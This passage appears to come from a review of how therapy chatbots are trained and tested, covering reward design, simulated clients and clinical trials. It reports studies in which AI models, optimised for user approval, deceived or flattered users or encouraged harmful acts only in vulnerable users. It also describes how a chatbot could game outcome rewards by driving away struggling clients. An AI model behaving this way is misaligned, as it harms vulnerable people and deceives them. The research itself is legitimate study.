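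Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, use three numbers instead of one. The coordinates x, y and z stand for a simulated user's unmet needs for understanding, emotional warmth and active support. After each reply, an AI judge decides how far each need has shrunk or grown. The user's distance from having every need met is

φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and the reward for turn t is the reduction in that distance:

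rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ.

A user who starts at (3, 4, 12) has a distance of 13. If the first reply reduces the last coordinate to zero, the distance falls to 5 and the reply gets a reward of 8. Scoring each reply by the remaining distance would be less fair, because a poor reply would score well whenever earlier replies had already made the distance small.

Over a conversation of n turns, the rewards add up to

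(φ₀ − φ₁) + (φ₁ − φ₂) + … + (φₙ₋₁ − φₙ) = φ₀ − φₙ.

When the rewards are added up, every distance in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the starting distance minus the final one. If the distances run 13, 5, 6, 2, the rewards are 8, −1 and 4, which make 11. A conversation that ran 13, 20, 25, 2 would also earn 11, although the user felt much worse for most of it. In MICA, each further turn multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.95, so the cancellation isn't exact. It is exact for some of the comparison models, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained on the plain sum.

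A total that depends on where the conversation ends is much like the result of a game. The designers have reintroduced an end state by defining a zero point, where the user's needs for empathy are "fully satisfied". Unlike checkmate, this end state is open to dispute, because the designers chose which needs count and a language model scores how nearly the counsellor has met them. Ruth, the client in the earlier example, could reach zero in an evening and then go home to the partner who was hurting her.

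Rewards of this type are sound when a task already has a true reward, such as winning. Programmers add the reductions in distance as early hints, and because the reductions cancel out, the hints don't change which strategy is best. MICA has no true reward, so the hints are its only goal.

Training raised the largest model's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, the benchmark that supplied MICA's simulated users and scoring method. The model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence. Training with a different AI judge made little difference, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned one judge's quirks, but all three judges used the same definition of success.

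### Can a reward model recognise a good reply?

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on CBT. They collected 118 cases of six sessions each from the American Psychological Association, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. At thousands of points in them, they compared the counsellor's line with replies that language models had written to be subtly harmful. The harms were based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

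The best of the 16 models overall preferred the counsellor's line in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test, where it had to prefer that line to four harmful alternatives at once, it succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2-exp did better on the harder test, at 73.4%, but worse on pairs, at 78.0%.

Zhou and colleagues think the drop shows that tests on pairs overestimate reward models. But some drop is unavoidable, because a model with an 86.5% chance of being right in each of four independent comparisons would get all four right only 56% of the time (0.865⁴). The failures still matter, because a chatbot in training tries many replies and learns from those that score highest. On a third of the harder questions, the best model gave at least one harmful reply a score equal to or higher than that of the counsellor's line.

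Some of the counsellor's lines are a real counsellor's words and others come from synthetic cases. Nobody has tested whether a different reply would have helped the client more. But three licensed CBT practitioners each judged 200 of the pairs and chose the counsellor's line in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

Harms that build up over time were among the hardest to detect. The models were better at detecting a counsellor who was judgemental or didn't listen than replies meant to leave clients with more problems after therapy or less hope. Unlike contempt, a client's feelings next month can't be observed in a single reply. Unpleasant feelings during therapy were also hard to detect, but it is less clear whether they should count as harm, since exposure therapy causes them on purpose.

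### Approval from users

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can make it less safe, according to early evidence from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In the therapy setting, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence, drug use and theft.

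Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from clues in their background and encouraged harmful wishes only in them.

Invented figures can show why training favours this strategy. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Sensible advice gets approval from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets approval from 10% and 90%. Average approval is 88.6% if everyone gets sensible advice and 11.6% if everyone gets encouragement. It rises to 90.0% if ordinary users get sensible advice and vulnerable users get encouragement. A developer who watches only the average would see a slight improvement.

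Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But in a separate travel-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips.

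The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. The model was also very weak by current standards.

A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached real users through an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

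The new version did well in automatic tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might reduce flattery, but a client can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that does nothing for their depression.

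Later research confirms that people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges flagged as potentially disempowering. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred such exchanges too.

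The best evidence on longer use comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after conversations, and more understood by the chatbot, than people with the neutral one. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

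However, they didn't feel more understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The participants weren't patients in treatment, and they spent as much time with others as before. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, which a developer who rewarded approval or repeat use would also have chosen.

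### Rewarding recovery weeks later

A reward based on later outcomes might solve the problem. A developer could wait two months and reward the fall in users' PHQ-9 scores, along with improvements in their work and relationships, instead of asking whether they liked a reply. Flattery that left users as depressed as before would then earn no reward. If the developer waited six months, a chatbot could also be rewarded for supporting Ruth through the bad month after she left her partner. This is a good answer to much of the criticism of present rewards, but it is hard to put into practice.

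One obstacle to training a chatbot on real clients' results is the delay. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained their smaller models on 727 scenarios, going through them twice in batches of 16, which makes about 90 rounds of learning. If developers had to wait eight weeks for clients' results in each round, training would take about 14 years. They could use larger batches and fewer rounds, or learn from old records, but those records would show how clients responded to an earlier chatbot or a human counsellor, not to the chatbot being trained.

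The data would also be sparse. Eight sessions with 20 replies each contain 160 replies but produce only one final result, which also depends on the client's job, family and luck. Suppose one change of wording lowers the final PHQ-9 score by 0.1 points on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 5.4. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, an experiment needs about

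15.7 × (5.4 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 46,000

clients in each of two groups. That would settle a single choice of wording.

Many clients would never send a final score. Most clients in the text-counselling studies described earlier didn't answer even a short question about how the conversation had gone. If the reward ignores clients who disappear, a chatbot can score better by driving away those who aren't improving. Suppose 60 clients improve by 8 points and 40 don't improve at all, for an average improvement of 4.8 points. A chatbot that drives away 30 of the 40 raises the measured average to 6.9 without helping anyone. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure would penalize the chatbot when people leave because they feel well, and reward it for keeping them talking.

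Even with complete results, the developer would have to work out which replies helped the client, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The simplest method gives every reply in a conversation the same score, so a clumsy remark in a successful course of therapy scores as high as the remark that helped most. A game program can go back to a position and try another move, but nobody can return a client to an earlier point in therapy and try a different reply.

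MICA offers a partial solution. For each scenario, the program runs four simulated conversations. It compares progress from a given turn onwards with progress from the same turn in the other conversations, and it compares the immediate effect of each reply with the average effect across all four. The two comparisons count equally. One small model trained this way scored 58.2 on EMPA, compared with 28.2 when a standard method gave each whole conversation a single score. Assigning credit more precisely helps a model learn, but the method needs a score after every reply, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues admit is hard to get in many real settings. In MICA, an AI judge provides these scores, so the problem that measuring recovery was supposed to solve remains.

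*PsychAgent* (2026) aims to maximise total therapeutic effectiveness over a series of sessions. This can give an early session credit for its effect on later ones, but someone still has to decide how to score each session.

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing whole chatbots instead of sentences. They could train several versions on quick substitute rewards, assign clients to them at random and keep the version whose clients recover best. This wouldn't show which replies had helped. But by the same calculation, detecting a one-point difference on the PHQ-9 between two versions would take about 460 clients in each group, if all of them return the final questionnaire.

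## Can simulated clients replace the other player?

A developer who can't recruit hundreds of clients or wait weeks for their scores can have a language model play the client. Most of the training methods described so far did this. It looks much like AlphaZero's training, where the opponent was also software (AlphaZero itself).

That opponent played terribly at first, but this did no lasting harm because it only chose moves, while the rules determined where each move led and who had won. If both sides overrated some sacrifice, they would eventually lose games because of it, and those losses would correct the error.

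A simulated client also stands in for the rules. The best reply depends on P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each way a client might respond to it. Nobody knows these probabilities for real clients, so the counsellor learns to maximise

Σ P_sim(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) instead of Σ P_real(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

Suppose an early suggestion helps 30% of real clients and an open question helps 50%. If the simulated clients respond well to 90% of suggestions and 60% of questions, the chatbot will learn to make suggestions. A million more practice conversations would make its estimate of the 90% more precise, but no closer to the 30% for real clients.

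In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on writing tasks rather than therapy. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side.

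The first assistant's score with its role-playing partner had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of its comparisons with the original. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made the most difference to creative writing and no clear difference to maths and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. Counselling is more like creative writing in this respect.

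*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and reports that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate people more faithfully.

### How developers build a client

The simplest simulated client is a language model prompted to play, say, a student with depression. Such clients cooperate too much. They reveal painful secrets as soon as the counsellor asks, accept every new way of looking at the problem and resolve it in one session. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to sketchy life histories and to the model being able to draw on everything in its prompt from the start.

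Their own simulator starts from a case history covering the current problem, its trigger, what made the person vulnerable, what keeps the problem going and what might help. A language model adds ways of coping, expectations of other people and beliefs such as "If I need too much from people, they'll pull away".

The client talks about some of this freely and guards the rest. Each guarded item has a trust threshold from 1 to 4, low for trouble getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. Trust starts at 2.5, and the program can raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. A memory with a threshold of 3.5 stays hidden until trust has risen by one point, which takes at least two exchanges. If the therapist asks about it too early, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

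Other developers start from published cases or train the model further. For *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) adapted three cases from a psychiatric casebook into simulated patients who can leave if the therapist is dismissive or intrusive. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a model trained to play a resistant client, first on examples and then through reinforcement learning on its reasoning about the client's motives.

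All these designs rely on assumptions about what clients are like. The trust rules in PatientAct draw on a study of 212 real counselling sessions, in which trust usually rose in small steps, while drops were rarer but larger. However, a language model classifies which replies build trust, so a chatbot trained with this client would learn to produce whatever replies that model classifies as trust-building.

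### Self-play with GPT-4o

In *Conversational Self-Play for Discovering and Understanding Psychotherapy Approaches*, Kampman, Xing and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play both therapist and client, an arrangement close to AlphaZero's. Inspired by AlphaGo's "Move 37", which surprised human experts, they hoped that self-play might also reveal unfamiliar ways of doing therapy.

A professional counsellor wrote prompts for five clients, ranging from one with a single symptom of depression to one with all nine. The moderately depressed client is Sarah, a 22-year-old student in Singapore who has lost interest in painting and feels like a burden to her family. In her prompt, the counsellor tells the model to reveal her struggles slowly and not to accept advice easily. Each client had 100 conversations of ten exchanges, and a separate language model classified the therapist's main approach in each.

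The therapist mostly used four established approaches: CBT, motivational interviewing, person-centred therapy and solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on goals and times when the problem was absent. It used less solution-focused and more person-centred therapy with more severely depressed clients. Kampman and colleagues think this reproduces known patterns in human therapy.

The study could not show that any of these conversations would help someone. It used no reward or training, so neither player improved, and no real client took part. The conversations also had no natural end, because the prompts told Sarah to want a long conversation and the therapist to keep her talking if she tried to leave.

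It was also poorly suited to finding a Move 37. Sorting conversations by their main approach tends to hide anything unfamiliar, and Kampman and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly replicated known techniques. Go players could take Move 37 seriously because AlphaGo went on to win, but no comparable result would show that a simulated therapist's strange remark was a good one.

### Seventeen models and the average patient

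Simulated clients can be convincing individually but misleading as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared questionnaire answers from 17 models with those of real people who had the same total score. The models answered from one-line descriptions of patients, such as one with moderate depression. For the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, the real answers came from 41,714 American adults.

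At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, at least 99% of the models' forms included all of the first eight symptoms. Only 47% to 62% of real people with the same totals reported all eight. "Not at all" made up at most 4.5% of the models' answers, compared with 10% to 15% of real people's.

To measure variation, the researchers took two forms with the same total and added up the differences between their answers:

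difference = |x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … + |x₉ − x′₉|.

Suppose one person answers 2 to all nine questions on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and another answers 3 to six of them and 0 to the other three. Both score 18, but their answers differ by 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12 points. By this measure, at PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients from the same model. Across eight questionnaires, including ones on problems such as anxiety and disordered eating, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients.

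The proposed explanation is that a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity in its prompt. Every PHQ-9 question concerns a core symptom of depression, so a "moderate" patient answers 2 to almost every question and scores near 18, which is too high for moderate depression.

| Severity in the prompt | Correct PHQ-9 range | Median simulated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
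| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The models may have treated "mild" as a mild case of diagnosed depression, which usually means a score of at least 10. But when the prompt mentioned only a mild effect on daily life, the two models tested this way still scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

Even people who are faking resemble patients more closely than the models do. In an earlier study, students pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, they answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 37% as often as the genuinely injured students.

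The simulated patients were still too uniform with larger models, reasoning before answering, or detailed published personas. Giving the model a real person's PHQ-9 answers as private background before interviewing it worked best, restoring half to two thirds of the variation in the real answers. Developers can get such answers from public surveys.

Uniform patients can also make a bad product look good. The researchers had a program interview patients and rate their symptoms, then compared it with a rule that reports every symptom as present. With patients based on real answers, the program was correct on about 96% to 98% of the first eight symptoms and the rule on about 81%. With patients based only on a severity label, the two scored about the same, because almost no patient lacked a symptom.

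The 17 models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, and most of the real respondents were members of the public, not people in treatment. The lack of people in treatment probably matters little, because simulated patients also varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than 2,359 older Chinese adults entering a depression trial.

### Clients who recover too quickly

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) examined how simulated patients with depression behave in conversation. It ran two published simulators on seven language models and compared the transcripts with conversations between people. The people averaged 18 words a message, and the simulated patents averaged between 64 and 319. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the people were still describing their problems in a stuck, repetitive way. The simulated patients had mostly stopped doing this by about the third turn,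 and by the fourth their messages were quickly becoming positive.

Actors and crowdworkers had supplied the human conversations, so real clients might behave differently. But when 20 mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated transcripts, their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. (The simulators in each pair were at least four places apart, so this says little about close rivals.)

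Quick recovery is a serious fault in a simulated client used for training. The counsellor earns several of the rewards described earlier when the client's mood improves. If the client cheers up by the fourth turn whatever the counsellor writes, almost any reply will earn those rewards.

AI judges may miss such faults. Sabour and colleagues had people with a background in psychology rate transcripts from PatientAct and three earlier simulators. PatientAct came first on all five qualities, scoring 4.15 out of 5 for realism compared with 3.52 for the next best. GPT-5.4, using the same guidelines, also rated PatientAct highest for realism, but its top scorer for resistance was a simulator that the human raters had placed well behind PatientAct. The correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.37, depending on the quality.

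Some of this is noise, since the human raters agreed only moderately with one another. The disagreement was more consistent when the researchers removed the steps that choose the client's emotional reaction and behaviour. On all five qualities, the human ratings fell while GPT-5.4's rose. A developer who trusted the AI judge would have dropped steps that made the client more realistic to people.

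AI judges do better on narrower questions. In the PSI-Bench study, a language model labelled single messages as positive, negative or neutral, and matched the professionals' majority label 85% of the time.

### Practice for trainee counsellors

The best argument for simulated clients is that mistakes with them hurt nobody. Rizzi and colleagues point out that pilots spend hundreds of hours in simulators before they carry passengers, whereas trainee therapists develop most of their skills on real patients. A simulator can also present the same difficult case to fifty trainees, or to two versions of a chatbot. MyMentorLLM can't show whether people learn from simulated clients, because language models play its trainees and supervisors as well as its patients.

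*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors. Each counsellor talked to one simulated patient, practised on a second for 20 minutes and finished with a third. During the practice, one group could read AI feedback on their replies, with suggested alternatives. Software then measured how the share of replies showing each skill changed between the first and last conversations.

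| Share of replies with | Practice only | Practice and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong empathy | Down 9.6 points | Up 5.4 points |
| Strong reflection of what the patient said | Up 1.4 points | Up 3.7 points |
| Strong questions | Up 2.4 points | Up 6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | Down 5.9 points | Down 5.5 points |

With feedback, trainees' reflections and questions showed statistically significant improvement. Without it, trainees made significantly fewer poor suggestions but also showed significantly less empathy.

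Louie and colleagues attribute both changes partly to the simulated patients. The patients were prompted to resist suggestions, so trainees learned to make fewer bad ones. But the patients didn't respond differently to empathy, so trainees without feedback had little reason to keep showing it. The last patient was also less forthcoming than the others, which may have lowered empathy too. Both groups met that patient, though, so this can't easily explain the 15-point difference between them.

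The trainees didn't seem to notice the flaw. At least 88 of the 94 rated each patient as authentic, and the group without feedback became more confident in its listening and questioning. One participant, however, objected that the patients politely refused everything, whereas most real people would eventually agree "just to get you to shut up".

These results support simulated practice with feedback, at least for basic skills in the short term. They don't show that the trainees would do better with real clients, or that AI practice is better than ordinary teaching, because the study tested neither.

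### Testing and training chatbots

Simulated clients are also useful for finding faults in a chatbot. If it gives a dangerous reply to a simulated client in crisis, that is a fault even if the client is not typical, and safety benchmarks with simulated users depend on this. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing is of a fault, because the simulator may never write the message that would have led to a dangerous reply. Improvement in simulated clients is even weaker evidence of how many real clients will recover, because simulated clients tend to improve too easily.

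Training a counsellor on simulated clients might work if the simulator had learned from enough real clients. The results from Suh and colleagues are encouraging, but therapy transcripts are private and much harder to collect than requests for help with a blog post. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether training with their more realistic simulated clients produces better counsellors.

An easy safeguard is to test the chatbot with a simulator it didn't train with. Suh and colleagues trained two assistants that scored almost the same with the role-played user, 88.5 and 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant that had practised on the role-played user scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. This check can expose a chatbot that has learned one simulator's quirks, but it will miss any mistake that the simulators share. For example, all 17 models in *The Average Patient* produced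 patients who were too much alike.

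## What have clinical trials of therapy chatbots found?

Researchers test how chatbots affect real clients through randomised trials, which assign people by chance to either a chatbot or a comparison group. Several thousand people have now taken part. On average, depression fell slightly more among chatbot users than in the comparison groups, while the results for anxiety are less consistent. Most trials lasted only weeks, and most tested chatbots that choose from stored replies.

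### Woebot in 2017

One of the first trials gave 70 American college students either Woebot or an e-book for two weeks. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, list the effect on depression as d = 0.44 and find no significant effect on anxiety. The letter d stands for a standardised effect size:

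d = (average score in the comparison group − average score in the chatbot group) ÷ SD.

Dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, have a standard deviation of 5.4, an effect of 0.44 is a difference of about 2.4 points.

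For years people cited this trial as evidence that therapy chatbots work, but the app it tested, Woebot, was closed by its company in 2025. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, the commercial version seems to have relied on scripts until then.

### Therabot

Therabot runs on a language model that its developers at Dartmouth trained on dialogues they wrote to resemble CBT sessions. They then tested it in a trial that Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with clinical levels of symptoms, who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist, a comparison group that receives the treatment only after the trial ends. The app prompted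 its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

| Problem | Average fall in Therabot users' symptoms | Effect size against the waitlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 51% | About 0.85 |
| Generalised anxiety | 31% | About 0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk (concerns about weight and body image) | 19% | About 0.82 |

News reports mostly repeated the percentages, which compare users with their own starting scores and so include any improvement that would have happened anyway. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waitlist, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*. The waitlist group thus improved 43% as much as the Therabot group. The 3.5-point difference is still a good result, slightly above the roughly 3.3 points that researchers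 often treat as the smallest change that matters to patients.

The Therabot group was still doing better after eight weeks. But its members could use the chatbot throughout, and the waitlist group got access afterwards, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts once people stop using it.

About 95% of those offered Therabot used it. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent just over six hours with it. On a therapeutic alliance questionnaire, they gave it an average of 3.59 out of 5, similar to published scores for human outpatient therapy. Such scores may be easy for a program to get. When Woebot's makers compared scripted and generative versions of their app in 2023, users of the scripted version rated their bond with it at 3.9 out of 5.

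Staff reviewed conversations, and the app showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected content such as suicidal thoughts. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as giving medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so there was about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or 13 for every 100 users. At the per-user rate, a chatbot with a million users would need about 130,000 corrections in eight weeks. The trial did not measure how participants would have fared without these corrections.

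Therabot remains a research prototype. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the laboratory, was a finalist for an AI research prize in July 2026 and wrote about the work in *Science*, according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). In August, his colleague Michael Heinz described a more modest use than replacing therapists. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he imagines the chatbot guiding a patient through an exposure exercise they were given to do after a session.

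### A specialised chatbot against ChatGPT

People who can't get Therabot can use ChatGPT, as most people who seek this kind of help from AI already do, so they probably won't sit on a waitlist. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that guides users through solution-focused therapy. The researchers recruited 185 adults online and included 147 in the analysis. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have nine sessions with ChatMind, 60 were supposed to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

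When a chatbot does better than a waitlist, several things may be responsible:

difference from no treatment = effect of the specialised design + effect of talking to any chatbot + effect of expecting help.

ChatGPT supplies the second and much of the third, so comparing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT nearly isolates the first. In this trial, PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with questionnaires alone. That leaves a difference of 0.2 points for everything ChatMind's designers added.

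The 95% confidence interval for this difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. Kuta and colleagues planned a pilot that could detect only very large effects, so their results do not show that the two chatbots are equally good.

The results also don't show that either chatbot helps much. Both gains were below the 3.3-point threshold, and part of each was due to the questionnaire-only group getting slightly worse. Neither chatbot had a significant benefit on anxiety, wellbeing, or a second depression scale that also measures how much depression interferes with daily life.

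Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and more than a third of each group never returned the final questionnaire. ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code first, which may have discouraged some. Many participants joined through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and nobody was in psychiatric treatment. The ChatGPT comparison is also dated, since it used GPT-4o and its smaller version.

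Two older trials made a similar comparison. They tested MYLO, a program that asks students questions about a problem that is troubling them, against a version of ELIZA. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) combined their results and found no reliable advantage for MYLO on depression. The estimate slightly favoured ELIZA, but the interval was wide enough to include a large advantage for either program.

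### Comparisons with human help

*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial in Hong Kong that assigned 124 parents to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. Average depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell from 5.13 to 3.68 with the chatbot and from 5.46 to 4.76 with the hotline. The difference between these falls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was "comparable" to the hotline.

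The trial is a poor test of that. Most of the parents were hardly depressed at the start. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the second questionnaire, but only 41 of the 62 in the nurse group did, and the analysis left out the other 21. The chatbot drew on a database about COVID-19 vaccines and health regulations, an odd basis for treating depression. Participants filled in the second questionnaire straight after the contact (some needed reminders), although the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the chatbot or the nurses had any effect.

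A much better comparison came from Sweden in October 2026, in Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring's *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. Adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online CBT course, and most received written feedback on their homework about once a week. A human therapist wrote the feedback for 88 people, and a language model wrote it for another 88. A psychologist read every AI message before it was sent but changed none of them. The researchers also misled half of these participants, who had consented beforehand to possible deception, about who wrote their feedback.

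Before treatment, participants rated feedback from a human as more credible than feedback from an AI. Neither the actual source of the feedback nor what they were later told about it made a detectable difference to their symptoms. The AI group ended about one point worse than the human group on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, with an interval from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse.

Hlynsson and colleagues decided in advance that AI feedback would count as "non-inferior" if it was worse by less than 3.3 points, the smallest difference they considered important. The data are compatible with it being worse by as much as 5.9 points, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. It stopped early with 263 of the planned 480 participants, which left it only a 50–60% chance of a conclusive result.

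Even a clear result would have applied only to a narrow task, because the AI commented on homework in a structured course and never held an open conversation. The trial excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. Treatment as a whole did far better than a waitlist (d = 1.23), but that average includes 44 people who worked through the course without any feedback.

Other studies add a chatbot to human therapy. Im and Woo describe a study of 244 patients in group CBT in the English health service, where the recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among users of Limbic Care, an AI tool for practising between sessions. Patients were not randomly assigned to use it, so the users may have been more motivated from the start. Researchers at the company behind Limbic Care have since reported a randomised trial in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy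 (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), though engagement with therapy is not the same as recovery.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into a weighted average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers chatbots of every type. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) cover those based on CBT. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) covers trials for depression. A 2026 analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covers 20 trials of generative chatbots, which compose their own replies. Yesil summarises it in *Generative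 AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026).

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sohn and colleagues, all types | 38 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Generative chatbots, from Yesil | 20 (all outcomes) | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CBT | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* | 27 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
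| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |

All five averages favour chatbots, but many trials appear in more than one average, so the five are not independent. An effect of 0.31 is about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5.4. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would end up less depressed than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

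The average effect hasn't risen as language models have replaced scripts. An earlier review of 32 trials, covering research up to May 2022, found an effect of 0.29, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026). The estimate for generative chatbots is lower, and its interval includes zero under a stricter statistical method. These results don't prove that language models are no better than scripts, because the trials differ in their participants and comparison groups and used far weaker models than people use now.

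The trials' results also vary a lot, which the averages don't show. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, similar setting. For the 27 CBT trials, it runs from 0.13 in favour of the comparison group to 1.23 in favour of the chatbot. The interval is even wider for the 11 depression trials, and leaving out just the 2017 Woebot trial considerably reduced the variation among them.

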